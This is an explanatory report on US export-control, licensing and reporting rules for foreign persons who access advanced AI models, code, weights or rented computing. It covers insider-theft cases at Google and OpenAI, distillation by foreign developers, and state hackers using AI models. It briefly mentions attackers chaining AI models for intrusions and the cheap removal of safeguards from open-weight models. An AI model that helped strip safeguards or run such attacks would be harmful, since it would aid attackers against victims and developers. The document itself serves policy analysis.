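# Reporting and Access Rules for Foreign Nationals in Advanced AI Development

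## What is a foreign person, and what counts as access to an AI model?

Governments, especially that of the United States, have begun to regulate which foreigners may use advanced AI models, help to build them, or rent the computing power that trains them. Depending on the rule or proposal, a company must identify its foreign customers or employees to the authorities, check them, obtain a government licence for them, or exclude them. Most of the American measures rest on export-control law, which developed to control weapons, machine tools and chips, and which officials have recently begun applying to AI. They went furthest in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use two of the AI company's models.

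A Canadian engineer who lives in San Francisco on a work visa and writes software for an AI company is foreign under some US rules but not others. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls on civilian and dual-use technology, treats the engineer as foreign, so a colleague who shows the engineer controlled source code counts as exporting it to Canada. A cloud company that followed the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which deals with the identity of cloud customers, would treat the engineer as a US person, because the order's definition includes "any person located in the United States". Under the rule on remote computing that BIS (2026) announced on 15 November, the engineer's nationality does not matter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule depends on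 where the customer company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it can cover a start-up staffed entirely by Americans if the parent company is based in Shenzhen.

### Who is foreign

The main civilian rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations define a foreign person as any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual", broadly a refugee or someone with asylum. The term also covers foreign companies, international organisations and foreign governments, including individual embassies.

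BIS treats "foreign national" and "foreign person" as synonyms in the EAR. In everyday speech, however, a foreign national is anyone without US citizenship, including green-card holders, whom the EAR's definition leaves out. The difference matters when reading accounts of the June order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order covered "any foreign national", while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a licence requirement for "any foreign person". Anthropic's wording would lock out someone who has held a green card for twenty years if read in the everyday sense, but not if read in the EAR's sense. Officials use both terms too. The letter that partly relaxed the order, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempts "foreign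 national employees".

A green-card holder or refugee is therefore a foreign national but not a foreign person. Someone with both US and Canadian citizenship is neither. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exemption covers people to whom the government has already granted permanent residence, citizenship or protection, so our engineer remains a foreign person while a green-card application is pending. Tourists, students, visiting scholars and diplomats are also foreign persons.

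The engineer can be both a foreign person and a US person under the same regulations. For certain sections of the EAR, BIS defines "U.S. person" to include anyone physically in the United States. One of those sections forbids US persons to support missile and other weapons programmes. A colleague who shows the engineer a controlled file is therefore sharing it with a foreign person, but the engineer is also barred, as a US person, from helping a missile maker abroad.

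### Deemed exports, and which country counts

An export is normally a shipment or transmission out of the country. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which BIS calls a deemed export. A release happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology or sees controlled code by inspecting something, such as a shared screen, or when somebody passes either on in speech or writing. The rule covers source code, the text that programmers write, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. "Technology" means, roughly, information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI model fits that description.

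Before showing technology to the engineer, a company has to work out whether the engineer is a foreign person, which country the release counts as an export to, and whether that technology needs a licence for that country. Often it doesn't need one. BIS says in its FAQs that the technology may be "EAR99", meaning subject to the regulations but absent from the control list, or that a standing exception may apply. The same reasoning applies abroad, where BIS calls the release a deemed re-export. In the example in BIS's *Deemed exports*, a firm in country A that has received American technology may need a licence before sharing it with a worker from country B.

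The EAR assign a foreign person to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. BIS applies this test, in another of its *Deemed Exports FAQs*, to people who are citizens of two foreign countries, or citizens of one and permanent residents of another. For example, a Canadian citizen who later became a permanent resident of France counts as French. If the facts leave real doubt, a company can ask BIS, which will look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

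The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter than the EAR and cover military items and technical data, meaning the information needed to design, build or repair them. The ITAR definition of a foreign person, reproduced in eCFR's *Foreign person*, is nearly identical to the one in the EAR, but the ITAR can treat a release to that person as an export to more countries. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, which compares the two tests, explains that under the ITAR a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. State Department guidance in *FAQs Licensing ForeignPersons* (2008) also treats a birthplace outside the country of citizenship as raising the question of dual nationality. Mississippi State University's *how the EAR and ITAR define foreign nationals for access purposes*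 gives the example of a permanent resident of Canada, born in France, who is both Canadian and French for licensing purposes.

That example is harmless because France is an ally. Suppose instead that our engineer was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen. The EAR treat the engineer as Canadian, but the ITAR treat the engineer as both Canadian and Chinese, even if the Chinese citizenship lapsed long ago. The ITAR also carry a licensing policy of denial for Chinese nationals, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes. This matters to AI companies as well as arms makers because, Just Security argues, a company cannot always know in advance whether a model's output will be EAR technology or ITAR technical data. Neither test measures loyalty. An employer can apply the EAR test with one or two documents, while the ITAR test requires something closer to a life history.

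### What a person can reach

"Access to an AI model" can mean at least five different things, and a rule that makes sense for one can be pointless or seriously harmful for another.

Most people only ever use a finished model, through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The request goes to the company's servers, and the user receives only the model's output. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, never leave those servers, as Rozenshtein stresses. Just Security argues that some outputs could themselves be controlled information, depending on what the user asked and what the model produced. One of the main legal disputes of 2026 is whether the access itself is an export.

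An employee who works with an unreleased model also types questions and reads answers, but the risk is greater because internal models are typically more capable than the public version and have fewer restrictions. The employee may also have to draw out dangerous material on purpose. Before a release, companies test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a test that draws out such help could release controlled information to the person running it.

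Access can also mean seeing the training code and research results, which contain the knowledge of how to build the next model. The deemed-export rule fits this kind of access most naturally, since it names source code and covers reading it. However, published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR at all, which is a large exemption. Anyone may read a method in a conference paper, but access to the same method in an internal memo may be restricted if it meets the definition of controlled technology.

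Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so a company cannot end that person's access by closing an account or taking them off a project. Few employees need to be able to move the weights, and an engineer can query a model without that ability. Under the EAR, sending or storing unclassified technology with strong end-to-end encryption is not an export, provided that nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. But someone who hands over a password or key, knowing that this will release controlled technology or software, needs the same authorisation as for handing over the technology or software itself. Certain model weights got their own entry on the control list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that had created the entry, and BIS deleted the entry in November 2026, in the same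 rule that dealt with remote computing.

A customer who rents computing power can use their own code and data to train a new model without access to anyone else's. Executive Order 13984 describes the service as one on which customers can run software "that is not predefined", so the provider may know how many machines a customer uses without knowing what the machines are doing. A rule on this kind of access governs who may build a model, and it covers people whom no control on existing models would cover.

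### Report, vet, license, ban

Rules on foreign access have four levels of strictness. The mildest, reporting, requires the company to tell an agency which foreign persons have access and to what, or to keep records that the agency can request. The foreign person supplies some details and otherwise works as before.

Vetting means checking people before they get access. Providers vet customers through a know-your-customer check, which verifies who the customer is and, for a company, who owns it. The 2021 order told the Commerce Department to propose such a rule for foreign users of cloud services. The information listed in the Federal Register includes the customer's name, national identification number, address, means of payment, telephone number and the internet addresses they log in from. For employees, Just Security proposes stricter checks for those with more access. Most staff would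 need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would face questions about travel, contacts and money abroad, and the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face even closer scrutiny.

Under a licensing rule, a company must get government approval before giving a foreign person access to controlled technology. For a deemed export, each application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the license is approved. Approval can carry conditions, such as a technology control plan, which is the company's written rules on who may access what.

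Under a ban, the company refuses or removes the person, who cannot gain access by applying or passing a check. According to reporting that Just Security cites, Trump administration officials floated banning foreign employees of US AI companies from accessing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, but dropped the ban from a June 2026 executive order after industry objected.

Dated entries in the table refer to actual rules or ideas. The others show what a rule of that strength would involve.

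| Kind of access | Report | Vet | License | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App or programming interface | Tell an agency who the foreign customers are | Check identity before opening an account | June 2026 order on two Anthropic models | Close foreign persons' accounts |
| Unreleased model | List the foreign staff who test it | Review ties abroad | June 2026 order, which included Anthropic's staff | Bar foreign staff from frontier models (floated before June 2026) |
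| Code and research results | Log which foreign staff read them | Search government lists | Deemed-export rule, if the material is controlled | Keep foreign staff off the project |
| Weights | Record who can copy or move them | Continuous background checks | Control-list entry (January 2025 to November 2026) | Give the keys to US persons only |
| Rented computing power | Report large foreign training runs | Identity checks (2021 order) | November 2026 rule, by company headquarters | Close accounts linked to malicious cyber activity (2021 order) |

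The columns overlap in practice. Under the ITAR, officials always refuse licences for Chinese nationals, so the licence requirement is in effect a ban. A licence rule can also shut out people it was not meant to exclude. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so in June 2026 it switched the two models off for everyone.

The June order was an is-informed letter. Normally BIS imposes a licence requirement by publishing a rule or adding a name to a public list, and everyone must then comply. In an is-informed letter, it tells one company or university that specified transactions now need a licence. BIS (2024) explains in its guidance to industry that each letter sets out what it covers, how officials will judge applications and how to submit them. Ignoring a letter carries the same administrative or criminal penalties as breaking any other licence requirement. Letters appeal to the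 government because they take effect at once, without public notice or a comment period, and BIS had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But a letter binds only its recipient, so a competitor with an equally capable model can go on serving foreign customers until BIS writes to it too.

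## What threats are these rules meant to stop?

Rules on foreign access respond to several threats that have little in common. An employee may copy a company's code or model weights, or leave with its research ideas. A foreign government may pressure an employee's relatives to get the employee's help. A foreign company may train a model on an American model's answers, which developers call distillation. Foreign armed forces may use an American model for hacking. Vetting the Canadian engineer might help prevent theft by staff, but it does nothing about a customer abroad who signs up under a false name.

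### Employees who copy files

The best-documented theft from an AI company was at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is trade-secret theft intended to benefit a foreign government. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding took more than two thousand pages between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information would help a competitor build the machines that train large models. The department's list of stolen secrets does not include any model weights.

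While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, then began founding a second one and acted as its chief executive. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied for a "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programmes the Chinese government uses to recruit experts from abroad.

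Google took about a year and a half to discover the copying. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In December 2023 Google noticed a later upload and questioned him. He said he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor conference in Beijing.

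In another case, a federal grand jury indicted three engineers from San Jose, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali, for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, for theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, and for obstruction of justice. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges transfers of confidential data to unauthorised places, including Iran. The charges do not include economic espionage, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the engineers meant to help a foreign government.

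Weights are probably the most valuable files an insider could take, because a stolen copy works as well as the original. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, lists 38 ways an attacker could get them, from stolen passwords to bribed staff and tampered hardware. It sorts attackers into five levels of ability, from amateurs to the most capable states, and describes the defences each level would require. Defenders have one advantage with weights, because a company can keep them on a few guarded servers and let very few people move them.

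### Employees who carry away ideas

A company cannot lock up its research methods in the same way, because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of such methods in computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year, which the paper rounds to threefold. At the eight-month halving rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as the leaders to get the same result. Stealing the leaders' methods could in principle close that gap.

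The estimate probably overstates the value of secrets. Some of the largest gains in that period came from methods that anyone could read about, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The eightfold figure applies to a competitor who knows none of the methods, and a real competitor would already know many of them. But leading companies now publish less, so secret methods may account for more of the progress than they did then.

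Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which methods can leak. The experts they consulted rated human spying and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, including the least capable. Some people leak methods without bad intent, by talking too freely at a conference or over dinner, and an American researcher can do that as easily as a foreign one. The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, giving each person only the part of the research that they need, regardless of nationality. At the two highest of their five security levels, companies would also need sealed facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They do not say that companies should go this far, and they expect protecting methods to reduce productivity more than protecting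 model weights would.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is accused of installing a hidden audio recorder at the company. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. According to the complaint, OpenAI staff found the recorder in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there around 28 September. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan was not authorised to use the room, but security cameras had recorded him nearby on several dates.

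*Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives more details from the complaint. Alfozan allegedly used a workplace tool to ask where the company's leaders sat and met. Someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building a continuous recorder and encrypting its memory card. On 5 October, he allegedly entered the room and looked behind the television. That same day, security staff found his unattended bag in another room with a similar recorder inside. FBI agents arrested him four days later.

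Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or spying for Saudi Arabia. According to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026), their court filings also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential material. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) adds that investigators found dozens of meeting recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content.

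The alleged Saudi connection of a former OpenAI worker accused of bugging a conference room is based on his contacts. Ortutay and Marcelo (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*, report that prosecutors claim a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. They also report that a Saudi military official paid for the one-way flight his wife and son took the day after his arrest. His lawyers say he had bought the family's original tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged bugging.

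Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage. In his motion for release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), he claimed that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that he wrongly presumed their investigation was complete. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier kept him in jail, allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to revoke the release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want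 to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives 3 December as the hearing date.

Alfozan's lawyers say he has held a green card since 2020 and had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for November. His green card means he is not a foreign person under the export rules, so OpenAI would not have needed a licence to show him anything.

### Would a rule have caught them?

An older case from outside AI is a useful comparison because it involves a citizen. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees, Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo, with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia, as the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* records. They had allegedly passed users' private information to Saudi officials. Alzabarah was a Saudi national and Abouammo a US citizen, according to *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi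 Arabia*. In August 2022 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Abouammo of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Alzabarah had fled the country and has not stood trial.

The table applies four measures to each case, assuming that reports and licences cover only foreign persons and that background checks and access limits cover all staff.

| Person | Report to government | Background check | Licence | Internal access limit |
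|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google (convicted) | Might list his name, but not his uploads | Too early at hiring; a later check might find the start-ups | Only if he was a foreign person and the files were controlled | Yes, if it blocked uploads to personal accounts |
| Alfozan, OpenAI (charged) | No: green-card holder | Perhaps, if it covered foreign contacts | No: green-card holder | Had no right to use the room; a locked door might have helped |
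| Three engineers, Iran case (charged) | Only those who were foreign persons | Might find ties to Iran, which many innocent engineers also have | Only for foreign persons and controlled files | Perhaps, if it blocked copying to outside locations |
| Alzabarah, Twitter (charged) | Only if he had no green card | Perhaps, if it covered foreign contacts | No: user data is not controlled technology | Yes, if it restricted who could open users' accounts |
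| Abouammo, Twitter (convicted) | No: citizen | Perhaps, if it covered foreign contacts | No: citizen | Yes, for the same reason |

Ding's entries are uncertain because the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* (2024) describes him only as a Chinese national, a term that also covers green-card holders from China.

Reporting works worst because a list of names shows who has access but not who is copying anything. The list would be more useful if an intelligence agency already had information to match against it, such as the names of applicants to Chinese talent plans. A licence review may come too early. Officials judge a foreign employee partly on a résumé, and Google hired Ding in 2019, about three years before the earliest talks with a Chinese company that appear in the trial evidence.

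Internal limits do better because they act on the copying itself, whoever does it, but they still have to work in practice. The complaint says Alfozan walked into the conference room although OpenAI had not authorised him to use it. If the allegations are true, somebody exposed him by looking behind the television and then checking the camera footage.

AI companies now spend heavily on such defences. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other staff cannot enter. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own employees. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the data company Revelio Labs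 showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

### How common is insider theft?

Court cases don't show how common these thefts are. An FBI official called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic-espionage charges, and one conviction is not enough to estimate a rate. A theft reaches court only if somebody notices it, the company reports it instead of quietly dismissing the employee, and prosecutors decide to bring charges. Ding nearly escaped notice. If he had stayed away from the investor conference, Google might have accepted his explanation and never found the two thousand pages. There may be many such people or almost none. The rise in counterintelligence hiring shows that companies are worried,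 but they would be worried whether thefts were common or rare.

The cases are also a poor guide to who steals secrets. Economic espionage is by definition meant to benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, so most people prosecuted for it will have foreign ties. An American who takes the same files to an American competitor may face only a civil suit. Investigators who watch Chinese or Iranian staff more closely will also find more offenders among them, even if all groups steal at the same rate. A fair comparison would require the number of citizens and foreigners with access to secrets and the number of thefts by each group, including undetected ones. I know of no AI company that has published such figures.

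### Pressure on staff, and nationality as a warning sign

The argument for treating nationality as a risk is that a government can put pressure on its citizens abroad even if they don't want to help it. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and makes no exception for citizens abroad. A Chinese engineer in San Francisco may be unwilling to help, but may have parents in Shanghai whom officials can visit. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a congressional commission, Lohn (2026) says that China has both tempted and coerced AI researchers into going there, and gives Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign in which Chinese agents press people abroad to return, as an example of coercion. According to Constantin, Anthropic also warned investors before its stock-market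 listing that state-backed actors could pressure its staff.

Nationality is also easy to check. An employer can read a passport in a minute, while an investigation of someone's friends, finances and family takes weeks, intrudes on their private life and depends partly on honest answers. If only a few governments are trying hard to steal from AI companies, and they can most easily reach their own citizens, those citizens will pose a higher risk on average.

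Even if foreign employees pose a higher average risk of theft, that can be a poor reason to exclude them. Suppose a company has 1,500 foreign employees and 3,500 others, and that two of the foreign employees and one of the others are thieves. A foreign employee is then nearly five times as likely to be a thief, yet a ban on foreign staff would remove 1,498 innocent people and leave one thief in place. The real numbers are unknown, but whenever thieves are rare, almost everyone in the riskier group will be innocent.

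Nationality also matches the coercion threat badly, because the threat depends on family ties and a passport is only a rough guide to them. The EAR controls don't depend on whether the Canadian engineer born in Shanghai still has parents there, and a later American passport would lift the controls without making any such parents safer. A Chinese citizen whose whole family has moved to California may be harder to threaten.

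An intelligence service can get around rules on foreign staff by recruiting citizens. The people charged in the Twitter case include a US citizen, to whom such rules would not have applied. Anthropic also says that people have applied for its jobs under false identities, and an applicant with convincing American papers would pass a nationality test.

Critics of nationality rules prefer to look at contacts and conduct. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, lists warning signs such as a relationship that develops unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive work and encouragement to keep secrets. Ding's undisclosed job as head of a Chinese company and the Google files in his personal account were much stronger evidence than his nationality. But warning signs are easy to recognise once the culprit is known. Many innocent engineers talk to foreign start-ups,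 and no study of AI companies has measured how well such signs predict theft.

Still, the reply seems stronger than the case for exclusion. Nationality can be a reasonable ground for asking someone a few more questions about family and contacts before they get access to model weights, but it is too little information to decide whether they should get it. Restraint also has a practical benefit, because an employee under threat is more likely to tell the company if they won't lose their job for doing so.

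### Foreign companies that copy a model

A company can distill another company's model without help from an insider. It sends the model many questions, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy does not contain the original weights, but it can acquire some of the original's abilities for much less than they cost to develop.

Lohn told the commission that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of doing this. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party began a joint investigation in April 2026, and their chairmen wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from, to collect the outputs of American models. The committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests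 on such copying. Lohn leaves open how much of that progress comes from theft. The American companies have a commercial interest in the accusation, since cheap Chinese models take their customers.

Lohn says it is unclear whether distillation breaks the statutes on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. In April 2026 senators introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which might make distillation explicitly illegal, though Lohn doubts it is strong enough to deter model theft. At least one company has tried a technical defence. Code that leaked from Anthropic in 2026 included a routine for corrupting models trained to copy its product.

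Rules on foreign staff do not address distillation through fraudulent accounts, and rules on foreign customers help only if the provider can detect a false identity. A distiller using such accounts will not apply for a licence or appear in a report of foreign customers. Identity checks at least make each new account harder to open. Providers can also target the copying itself by limiting how much a customer can ask and by searching for many accounts that send similar questions. Lohn also wants the companies to share what they learn with one another and with the intelligence agencies, since an operator whom one company expels can move to another.

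### Foreign militaries and state hackers

Foreign governments may want to use an American model without copying it. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own task, and used them against real victims. The techniques were ordinary, but the AI could try many of them. Lohn says this came to light because the attacker was using Anthropic's models. This complicates a policy of exclusion, because a provider can monitor activity on its own servers but can't monitor an attacker who switches to a downloaded model.

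Such models have become much more capable. The House committees report that in September 2026 an American developer tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company on the Commerce Department's list of restricted firms, and found that it could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. This put it at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had seemed too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. A Chinese military unit therefore has little need for an American account to do this kind of work.

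Keeping foreign militaries away from a new American model may thus give cyber defenders only a few extra months. Lohn supports giving defenders early access to the strongest models so they can find and fix flaws first, but warns that many systems are patched slowly and that attackers can study each published patch to learn what it fixes. The extra months help only to the extent that hospitals, banks and power companies update their software.

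State hackers may also try to break in and steal the models outright. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) describes a December report which found that the two companies lack sufficient protection against sophisticated attacks by China and other governments. Such hackers need neither a job at the company nor an account with it, so reporting, vetting or licensing foreign persons would not keep them out. Lohn proposes regulating the companies' defences directly, through mandatory federal security standards for developers large enough to afford them. He also wants Congress to demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before it gives them public support.

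## What have lawmakers and agencies proposed that companies report?

Since 2021, two presidents, the Commerce Department and several members of Congress have drafted rules that would require companies to tell the government who rents their computers, who owns them, or what has gone wrong with their models. Almost none of these rules have taken effect. The drafters were mainly concerned with hackers abroad who rent American servers and attackers who steal model weights. The drafts hardly mention employees, who are the subject of most of the espionage cases.

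### Cloud providers and their foreign customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published in January, proposed one set of regulations to carry out two executive orders. The first, Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Foreign hackers had been renting American servers, launching attacks from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. The second, Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud providers to tell it when a foreign person used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

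Under the identity rules, a provider would collect the details listed in the 2021 order from every new customer, except for the national identification number. Commenters had persuaded the department that checking the number would be very burdensome and unnecessary. The provider would then determine which customers were foreign and verify only those. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of it or exercises substantial control, and verify the foreign ones.

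Most of this information would stay with the provider, which would keep it for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, in case investigators needed it. The government would get a description of the checking procedure and a yearly certificate showing how often the provider had failed to verify a foreign customer. A provider could be exempted from the identity rules if it convinced the Secretary of Commerce that it had a good programme for detecting and deterring abuse. The exemption would have let it monitor what customers do instead of checking who they are.

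The rules on AI training went further, because they would require the provider to send the government a named customer's details. The duty would begin when the provider had "knowledge" of a deal with a foreign person that resulted or could result in training a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Knowledge included awareness that this was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty by choosing not to investigate. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later notices. Until it wrote one, Order 14110 supplied a provisional test, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations on a computing cluster able to perform at least 10^20 operations per second.

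### One training run, reported

Suppose the Canadian engineer goes home to Toronto and founds a company to train a large model. On 1 March the company signs a contract with an American cloud provider for 60,000 chips for the 30 days of April, at $3 per chip per hour. Each chip can perform at most 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster's theoretical maximum is 1.2 × 10^20. Training rarely uses a chip's full capacity. At 40 per cent, the cluster performs 4.8 × 10^19 operations per second, or roughly 1.2 × 10^26 operations over the 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds). The run meets both parts of the provisional test.

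In the proposal's first worked example, as in this one, a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a model whose specifications meet the technical conditions. The provider would have 15 calendar days to report, so its deadline would be 16 March, two weeks before training began. Its report would look something like this.

| Required item | Entry for the Toronto company |
|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name, every trading name, and Canada as the country of incorporation |
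| Beneficial owners | The engineer, who holds 70 per cent, and an investor who holds 30 |
| Address | Head office, and the place the training request came from |
| Payment | Bank account and transaction numbers |
| Contact | Email address and telephone number |
| Logins | Internet addresses used to run the account, with the date and time of each use |
| Size of the run | About 1.2 × 10^26 operations |
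| Dates | 1 to 30 April |
| Training practices | Including the model of chip |
| Protection of the weights | Policies for storing the trained weights and controlling access to them |
| Past incidents | Any cybersecurity or insider incident in four years that exposed weights or source code |

Only the customer is likely to know the facts in the last two rows, so the provider would have to ask for them and then certify that the whole report was true, correct and complete. The department could then ask further questions, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer them.

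This report lists the engineer as an owner. It does not list the other people who work on the model, whatever their nationality, although the login records might help an investigator find some of them. It is also not required to include the model's purpose or the data that goes into it. Officials would therefore learn that a large foreign project exists and whom to ask about it, but not much about whether it was dangerous.

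If the Toronto company had gone through a foreign reseller, the reseller would have reported to the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the deal, by 31 March. A provider that failed to report would risk a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The contract in this example is worth about $130 million, so the maximum would be about $260 million. For wilful violations, the proposal added criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

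A customer that wanted to stay hidden could split the training between two providers. Each would then see about 6 × 10^25 operations and might have no reason to suspect that the other half existed. Splitting a run makes training slower and harder to engineer, so an honest company would have little reason to do it.

### What survived the 2025 revocation

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The department had not finalized its proposal by then, and it does not appear to have done so since.

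The revocation removed the basis for the department's proposed training reports and for requiring foreign resellers to run their own identity checks. Order 13984, a separate order, stayed in place. It still requires the department to propose identity checks on foreign customers and allows the Secretary to restrict accounts linked to malicious cyber activity. It also mentions "sub-lessees", so the department could argue that it can still require some checks on a reseller's customers. But the order is directed at the department, so cloud providers have no duty under it to check anyone until a final rule exists.

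For some customers, the government has since required licences instead of reports. BIS says the remote-computing rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting chips in third countries. If the Toronto company had a parent in Shenzhen, advanced chips for a data centre that supplied it with "significant" computing power would need a licence. With a Canadian parent, the same run needs neither a licence under that rule nor a report. Officials therefore have a strong control over Chinese customers but no routine way to learn about large training runs by companies from most other countries.

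The November rule contains one reporting duty, though it concerns hardware. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States. Exporters that use the exception must report the transactions.

### Developers: the proposals of 2024

Order 14110 also asked for reports from companies that build large models, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to collect them. The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government survey industries important to defence. US companies and individuals would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they had plans for the next six months to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. BIS would then have sent them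 questions about their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how the models had performed in safety tests.

The listed topics did not include foreign staff, but the last was a general category for other national security risks, which BIS might have used to ask about foreign staff. Like the cloud rule, this proposal was still a draft when Trump revoked the order behind it.

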